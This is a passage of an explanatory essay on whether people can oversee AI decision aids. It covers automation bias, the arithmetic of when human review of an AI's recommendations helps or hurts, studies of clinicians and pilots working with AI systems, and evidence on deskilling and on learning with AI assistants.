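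or about one in six. If the designers make the monitor more cautious, so that it detects 99 per cent of faulty pumps but raises an alarm for 17 per cent of sound ones, the probability drops to about 0.06, or one in eighteen. By the usual statistical measure, the monitor is just as good at telling faulty pumps from sound ones, but each alarm now gives the operator much weaker evidence of a fault.

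### Responsible without real authority

A family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist usually hands over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. A program that offers solutions takes over much of the authority, but the user remains responsible. She can overrule it in principle, but Woods warned that she may either reject everything it produces, perhaps by looking for reasons to call it unreliable, or accept everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for her. He called this the responsibility/authority double-bind, and cited reports of it with earlier decision aids and at an automated steel mill.

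A little algebra shows how the bind works. Let p be the probability, in the loan officer's judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Let A be what it costs her to accept a wrong recommendation, and B what it costs her to override a right one. Overriding is better for her only if

p × A > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (A + B)

If A and B are equal, she should override the recommendation whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If B is nine times A, she should override only when she is more than 90 per cent sure it is wrong. When the software recommends a refusal, A may be close to zero, because nobody finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. Then she would almost never gain by overruling it, however well she understood the shopkeeper's accounts.

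Training her to read scores better would change p but not the threshold. The bank could lower the threshold by punishing mistaken overrides less, or by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, so that it can discover mistaken refusals.

### Three studies of people and advising machines

Woods soon moved from a hypothetical machine to a real one. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who worked with an expert system.

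Later experimenters varied the machine's role directly. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of simulated flights because of bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four cases with one of three designs, so there were ten pilots per design:

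- With the first design, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- The second also let them ask for the shortest route within limits they set, for example no more than light turbulence.
- The third had all these tools, but the computer suggested a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

In the third case, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Pilots know that storms do not always follow the forecast. In the first case, one pilot who was sketching his own route moved it because he thought the storm "could move a little further south". Layton and colleagues used the third case to test whether pilots who began with the computer's suggestion would fail to use this kind of knowledge.

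Over the four cases, they found that the design strongly affected how the pilots reasoned and performed. A lack of authority cannot explain the difference, because pilots with the third design had every tool the others had and were free to reject the computer's suggestion. But with only ten pilots per design, the experiment cannot measure these effects precisely.

Software can also let the person answer first and then criticise her answer. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested such a program with medical technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood so that hospitals can choose safe blood for transfusions. Over four cases, the group that used the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group without any decision support. If the program had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance fewer than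 five times in a million (p < 0.000005). The same team published a fuller evaluation in 1999.

This shows that criticism can help, but not that it helps more than a recommendation would, because neither group used a program that gave its own answers. The pilots' experiment suggests that the choice could matter, since the pilots reasoned differently with designs that varied when and how much the computer helped.

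A bank could adapt the idea for its loan officer. She would read the shopkeeper's accounts and record her own view before the software responded. It might flag four months of falling takings that she had ignored, and she could explain that the council had dug up the street. She would be using what she knows, and the software would still catch things she missed. But if the bank still punished only mistaken approvals, she would have the same reason as before to refuse the loan.

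### Why a list of strengths is not enough

Designers have often tried to divide work between people and machines by giving each task to whichever does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts compared the abilities of people and machines in a 1951 report on air traffic control, and later versions of his comparison became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Fitts was cautious about automation. According to *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guide from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), he valued people's flexibility and wanted them to have active tasks.

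Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the method because it assumes that a machine can take over one task and leave the others unchanged. They argue that automation changes the remaining work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A list might assign routine cases to the software and unusual ones to the loan officer, but she may have learned to recognise unusual accounts by reading routine ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automation can expand human operators' problems instead of removing them.

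In a cockpit, one pilot calls for a flap setting and the other moves the handle, which a machine could also do. Hutchins thinks that airlines probably divided the task this way so that the pilot flying could keep his hands on the controls. But this division also lets the second pilot check that the speed is right for the setting. A designer who listed the task as "move the handle" and automated it could remove this check without realising that it existed.

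Dekker and Woods's objection doesn't settle what designers should automate or where they should stop, but it raises another question, which is how to make people and machines "get along together". The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), an American report, draws on research about teamwork for part of an answer. People and machines should be able to predict what the other will do, work from the same understanding of the situation, and redirect each other. The officer would need to know which applications the software handles badly, tell it about the roadworks, and have it recalculate the score without those four months. Some engineers now use a similar approach, called joint activity testing, to assess people and machines together.

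IFATCA applies the joint view to AI and includes the designer in the system, along with the technology and its operator. The federation represents people whose jobs automation could threaten, so it has an interest in keeping them at the controls. But its argument about blame does not depend on that interest. People build and use technology, so IFATCA regards every failure as a human one, leaving only the question of how to divide responsibility among the people involved. An engineer can therefore study the officer and the software as one system to find out why the shopkeeper was refused, and the bank can still hold particular people responsible for the refusal.

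## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

The loan officer can protect the shopkeeper from a bad refusal only if she notices that the software is wrong. She must also accept its correct recommendations, because each one she overturns is a mistake she has made herself.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the software is right with probability a. When it is right, the officer keeps its answer with probability r, and when it is wrong, she corrects it with probability w. Together they are right with probability

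joint accuracy = ar + (1 − a)w

The software alone would be right with probability a, so her review raises accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

(1 − a)w > a(1 − r)

If software is right 95 per cent of the time, it gets 1,900 of 2,000 applications right and 100 wrong. An officer who keeps 97 per cent of the right answers changes 57 of them to wrong ones, so she has to correct more than 57 of the 100 errors to improve accuracy. If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, she spoils about 59 right answers and has only 20 errors to correct. Even if she caught all 20, accuracy would fall to about 97 per cent. To improve on the software, she would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 99.

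Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the same condition and apply it to seven sets of medical data. In each set, doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The counts they publish give a, r and w for each set, and two of the sets make a useful contrast:

| | 12 radiologists, knee scans | 21 endoscopists, bowel videos |
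|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone (a) | 80% | 73% |
| Right AI answers that doctors kept (r) | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong AI answers that doctors corrected (w) | 66% | 42% |
| Value of w needed for review to help | 81% | 15% |
| Doctors and AI together | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors, but they also rejected one in five of its right answers. The endoscopists corrected fewer than half of the errors but still did better than the AI, because they rejected few right answers and had more errors to correct.

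In three of the seven sets, doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the doctors had been more accurate than the AI. Where the AI was more accurate, the doctors' review lowered its accuracy. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. They may be right, but a more accurate system also leaves fewer errors to correct, which by itself would produce part of the pattern. Some of the AI systems, including the one for knee scans, were simulated.

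### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

To measure w, researchers need to know which of the machine's answers are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three preregistered experiments, with predictions and methods published in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. Many people say the saucer costs £1, but it costs 50p.

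Some participants could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with a chatbot and some without. Those without it got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. People with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Their confidence was 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, and those who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

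Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating part of a problem while still reasoning about it. However, they infer surrender from the answers people gave, so a participant who checked the chatbot's reasoning carefully and missed the flaw counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading it. The 14-point drop is a better measure of the harm than the 80 per cent figure, which overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway.

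The second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for about half of its 485 participants. On puzzles without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the limit scored 71.3 per cent when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Those without the limit scored 80.0 and 20.4 per cent. People in a hurry therefore did much better with an accurate chatbot than without one, but much worse when the chatbot was wrong.

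In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed more of its right ones (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). This suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since general distrust would have led them to reject more of both. But they got only 45.5 per cent right when the chatbot was wrong, against 64.2 per cent when they worked without it.

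The formula shows how far that improvement goes. Solving it for a gives the highest machine accuracy at which review still helps:

a < w / (w + 1 − r)

When participants who received pay and feedback consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one about 37 per cent of the time. When it was right, they answered correctly 92 per cent of the time. At these rates, copying the chatbot would have served them better than judging its answers if it had been right more than about 82 per cent of the time.

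Shaw and Nave gave the payments and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback would be hard to provide at the bank, at least for refusals.

### Who resisted, and what puzzles can show

Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments with a small online sample, totalling 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it 73 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and got the puzzle right 20 per cent of the time. In the remaining 7 per cent of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

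People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers instead of correcting them. The odds were about four times as high for each increase of one standard deviation in trust. People who did well on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to follow wrong answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that making people less trusting would improve their judgment. It might just lead them to reject more right answers.

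The puzzles are informative because their answers are easy to check. If the saucer cost £1, the cup would cost £11 and the two together £12. Participants who accepted the wrong answer had usually not done this sum, which takes a few seconds, or had made a mistake in it. The loan officer would need much longer to check a credit score, so she has more reason not to do it.

But unlike the participants, she knows her trade, can ask colleagues, and may learn over months where the score tends to go wrong. The participants used the chatbot once, with little at stake, and had no reason to expect it to be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with better judgement can be sensible. Their experiments show that people often fail to notice planted errors in short problems, but they don't show how often professionals miss errors made by a tool they know well.

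### Testing people on the machine's failures

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study that came closer to real work, by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, the engineer who warned in the 1980s about machines that give answers. The researchers asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. A good judge would be very worried about the emergencies and less so about the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes that highlighted relevant data, both or neither.

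Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100 per cent is possible because the measure is how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. If people without AI rated emergencies four points higher than other cases, a fall of 100 per cent would erase that difference, and a fall of 120 per cent would leave people using AI slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

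The notes did little to help. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants followed an inaccurate prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the data beside it did not support it. Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so participants had the knowledge to correct the machine but did not use it.

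Morey and his colleagues think the prediction changed how participants read the case, so that they could not reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one. They do not blame laziness or a choice to let the machine decide. Shaw and Nave instead describe people who stop thinking once they have an answer. Pay and feedback can make people think harder, but that may not help if the machine's answer has already shaped what they see in the evidence.

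The engineers call their method joint activity testing. They test people and the machine together on cases where the machine does well, moderately well and badly, and they report each kind separately because an average would hide the failures. If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 ordinary cases contain about five errors, too few to estimate how well people correct them. Deliberately including failures lets the engineers measure w directly, but not how common failures are, so a hospital would also need to know a to tell whether the tool does more good than harm. The study also included too few licensed nurses to show whether experience protects people from being misled by the machine.

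### What experts miss

In one experiment, a machine's wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. This is strong evidence of automation bias, although real screening software is wrong much less often and no patient depended on the answers.

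People can also rely too much on a machine when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 per cent without the prompts but only 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

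Training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In another trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with help from a language model. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

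None of this is unique to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. But a faulty program can give the same bad advice in many places at once, and each user sees only a small part of the pattern. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor sees these alerts one at a time and gets none for the cases the model misses.

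### Where assistance clearly works

MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden, compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. Cancers that showed up before the next screening, which doctors might have missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives, because the trial did not measure deaths or count harmless cancers that women would have been better off not knowing about.

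Software that marks suspicious spots during a colonoscopy has also helped doctors. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

Sánchez suggests that these tools work because they point to a place that a doctor can look at and judge for herself. A diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much of the same reasoning as making it. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

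The Swedish result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. A screening programme can find more cancers even if its radiologists become worse at spotting the ones the software misses, as long as the software finds enough others. The trial measured how well the radiologists and the software did together, and did not show that the radiologists were good at catching the software's errors.

### When doctors turn down the right answer

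A doctor can also fail to notice that the machine is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work on six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Graders marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group a doctor was in. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who could use it had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

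Some doctors may have missed the right answer because they never asked GPT-4 the question that would have produced it, rather than because they rejected good advice. Many had little practice with chatbots (29 of the 50 used one less than once a month, or never had), while the researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. Goh and colleagues also warn against letting the model diagnose alone, because doctors had selected and summarised the information in each case.

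Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but there are others, and they are more encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a team led by Everett responded to Goh and colleagues' result by setting up a version of GPT-4 to work through cases jointly with doctors. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. The measures differ, so it makes sense to compare the figures only within a row:

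| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85%, in two versions | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, doctors with AI gave their own diagnoses first and then saw the model's. The doctor was wrong and the model was right 178 times, and doctors corrected themselves in only 85 of those cases. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers where the model agreed with the doctor, so fewer were at risk, and the result is weaker evidence that doctors resist the model's errors.

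These doctors were much more stubborn than Shaw and Nave's participants, possibly because they were experts who had already committed to an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a puzzle may not have one yet. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Other studies found gains too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their suggestions in 75 per cent of consultations with live AI help and 65 per cent without it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that 42 orthopaedic doctors improved after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Senior doctors' scores rose from 59 to 83 per cent, and less senior doctors' scores rose from 42 to 69 per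 cent. But every doctor worked through the same cases twice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

The results of single trials depend heavily on the task and the tool, so it helps to combine them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI systems older than today's chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

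People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have scored higher by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

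The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

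Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. This is consistent with the nursing study, where the notes failed to protect people from bad predictions, because an explanation can raise average performance without helping people spot errors.

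Most experiments have not found that people add anything to a machine that is better than they are, but *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that they can. GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. The pattern of their answers did not fit simple copying.

### Why accuracy is not control

Two loan officers could be equally accurate but have very different amounts of control. Suppose each makes 2,000 decisions using software that is right 95 per cent of the time. The first officer signs whatever it recommends, so she gets 1,900 right. The second keeps 97 per cent of the software's right answers and corrects 57 per cent of its wrong ones. She overturns 57 right answers and corrects 57 wrong ones, so she also gets 1,900 right. The bank would see no difference in accuracy, even though the second officer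 changed 114 of the software's decisions and the first changed none.

Changing decisions is not enough either, because an officer who overturned recommendations at random would affect what happened to applicants without exercising any judgement. The second officer overturns wrong recommendations 19 times as often as right ones (57 per cent against 3), which suggests she is responding to something in the files. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracking. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected wrong answers less than three times as often as right ones (20 per cent against 7). In the third experiment, when participants received pay and feedback, the ratio was more than five.

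Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If a machine is 99 per cent accurate, an officer who keeps 97 per cent of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones fixes 10 errors in 2,000 answers and introduces about 59. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done at least six times as much harm as each one she introduces. That might well be true for a nurse, because missing an emergency is far worse than visiting a patient who turns out to be fine.

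The formula also assumes a settled definition of a right answer. For the bank's software, a refusal is right if the applicant would have defaulted within twelve months. An officer might agree that the shopkeeper is likely to miss a payment and still want to offer him a smaller loan, or think that the bank should take more risks to keep local shops open. The records would count this as overturning a correct recommendation. Even if the software predicted default perfectly and left her no errors to catch, the bank would still have to decide whom to lend to.

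## Do people keep the skill to judge the machine's work?

A loan officer who learned her trade by reading accounts may be good at spotting a wrong credit score today but much worse in five years, because software now does the reading. This loss of unaided ability after a period of relying on a machine is called deskilling. If it affects the skills she uses to check the software, her oversight could weaken even though her screen, authority and job title stay the same.

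### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, mainly for people who run automated industrial plants. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest.
2. The people who remain mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. By the time someone takes over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.
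4. Skills fade without practice, and the automatic system now does the work that used to provide it.
5. People are therefore least prepared for the cases in which the plant most needs them.

The fourth step covers both physical and mental skills. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct herself. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and she can't easily tell whether something is wrong with the plant or she has misjudged the controls. She also forgets knowledge she rarely uses. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute, because people build this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would not have had that practice.

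Watching the machine is also hard. When very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can keep their attention on it for only about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

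Bainbridge drew on earlier research, but she did not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly.

### What airline pilots kept

Airline pilots are a good group to study because they have flown with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aeroplane by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

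Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade as well, so the result supports only part of her argument. But mental skills matter more for oversight, because a pilot has to recognise that something is wrong before she can use her physical skills to take over from the autopilot. Casner and colleagues had no record of how the same pilots performed before they used automation, so they could not show how much of the weakness was due to lost skill.

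### Two studies of colonoscopy

Doctors who use detection software during a colonoscopy still have to find any growths it misses. That takes much the same skill as working without the software, and two teams have measured whether doctors keep that skill.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

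Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate in the last phase did not differ significantly from the rate in the first for either group.

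| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, six of them experienced |
| Design | Researchers looked back at records | Researchers planned three phases in advance |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | On days without AI, while doctors still used it on other days | After the researchers had removed the AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
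| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Odds of a detection, after compared with before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The timing may explain part of the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so they may have become used to its prompts and looked less carefully without them. That would be a change of habit, which might disappear quickly. The Norwegian doctors went back to working entirely without AI, and a brief loss at the start of the last phase could have been too small to show in the average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary.

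The Norwegian study also had limited power to detect a loss. Its planners wanted 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a change of five percentage points. The less experienced doctors performed only 476 in the last phase, and three of them performed 25 or fewer. They were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. This interval overlaps the Polish one between 0.76 and 0.89, so a modest loss would fit both studies, although they counted different things.

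Any loss may have affected mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). But doctors find so few of these that the comparison is weak.

The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the fall in detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than before it was introduced, so either they were looking less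 carefully whether or not they used it, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

Together, the two studies give some reason to think that doctors' unaided detection can drop while they regularly use AI, but they don't show a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal for researchers to test, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials.

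### Missing a tool or being changed by it

People who do worse when someone switches off their software have not necessarily lost any skill. They may just miss a useful tool, as anyone would who had to multiply large numbers without pencil and paper. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, offer a framework that separates the two possibilities. In simplified form, it distinguishes two differences:

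gap when the tool is missing = result with AI − result without AI

change in the person = unaided result after using AI − unaided result after a different history

Suppose the loan officer judges 85 of 100 applications correctly with the software and 70 without it. The software helps her get 15 more right. To find out whether relying on it has also weakened her own judgment, the bank would need to test similar officers who had spent the same years reading accounts by hand. If they judge 78 correctly, relying on the software has lowered her score without it by about 8, whereas a score of 70 would mean she has lost no skill.

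A study that tests the same people before and after also needs a comparison group, because people change for other reasons. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked to an AI system that corrected the misconception, and others had a neutral conversation with one. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was about 37 points lower in the corrected group on a 100-point scale. Two months later the difference was 21 points. About 62 per cent of that shrinkage came from the neutral group, whose belief had weakened without any correction, rather than from the correction wearing off. The Polish study had no such comparison group, so it can't show how detection would have changed without the software.

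People who use AI can also learn to make its mistakes. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students practised a simulated diagnostic task. Some had help from an AI system that was usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case. When all the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI got 26 per cent of these cases wrong, while the others got 1 per cent wrong. The AI users did slightly better than the others on the cases the AI had judged correctly. They might do well on an ordinary test of skill, but they would supervise that system poorly because they had learned to make the same error.

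### Learning with AI's help

Bainbridge's point about successors concerns people who never acquire a skill. This is easier to study than deskilling because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works at Anthropic, an AI company, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

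The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them unaided. Shen and Tamkin think they learned by working through these errors. If so, an assistant that prevents beginners' mistakes also takes away practice in recognising them, which programmers need to review the assistant's code.

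Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The groups that asked for explanations or only asked about concepts averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, while those that relied on it to write or repair their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. The lowest scores came from four people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code, and they were also the slowest. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so stronger learners may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the programmers would have caught up after a few weeks at work.

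*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial, in which students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to tutor them, or with only their books and notes. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points out of 100 and the tutoring version by 36. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised with only books and notes, by 17 per cent in the original analysis. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

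The harm is less certain than the original analysis suggested. The researchers assigned whole classes, and students in the same class share a teacher and lessons, so the evidence amounts to 44 classes rather than hundreds of independent students. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues corrected for the small number of classes, the effect of the ordinary chatbot on exam scores could have been anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. The improvements during practice remained after the correction. The firmest conclusion is that students can do far better with AI but show no detectable gain without it minutes later.

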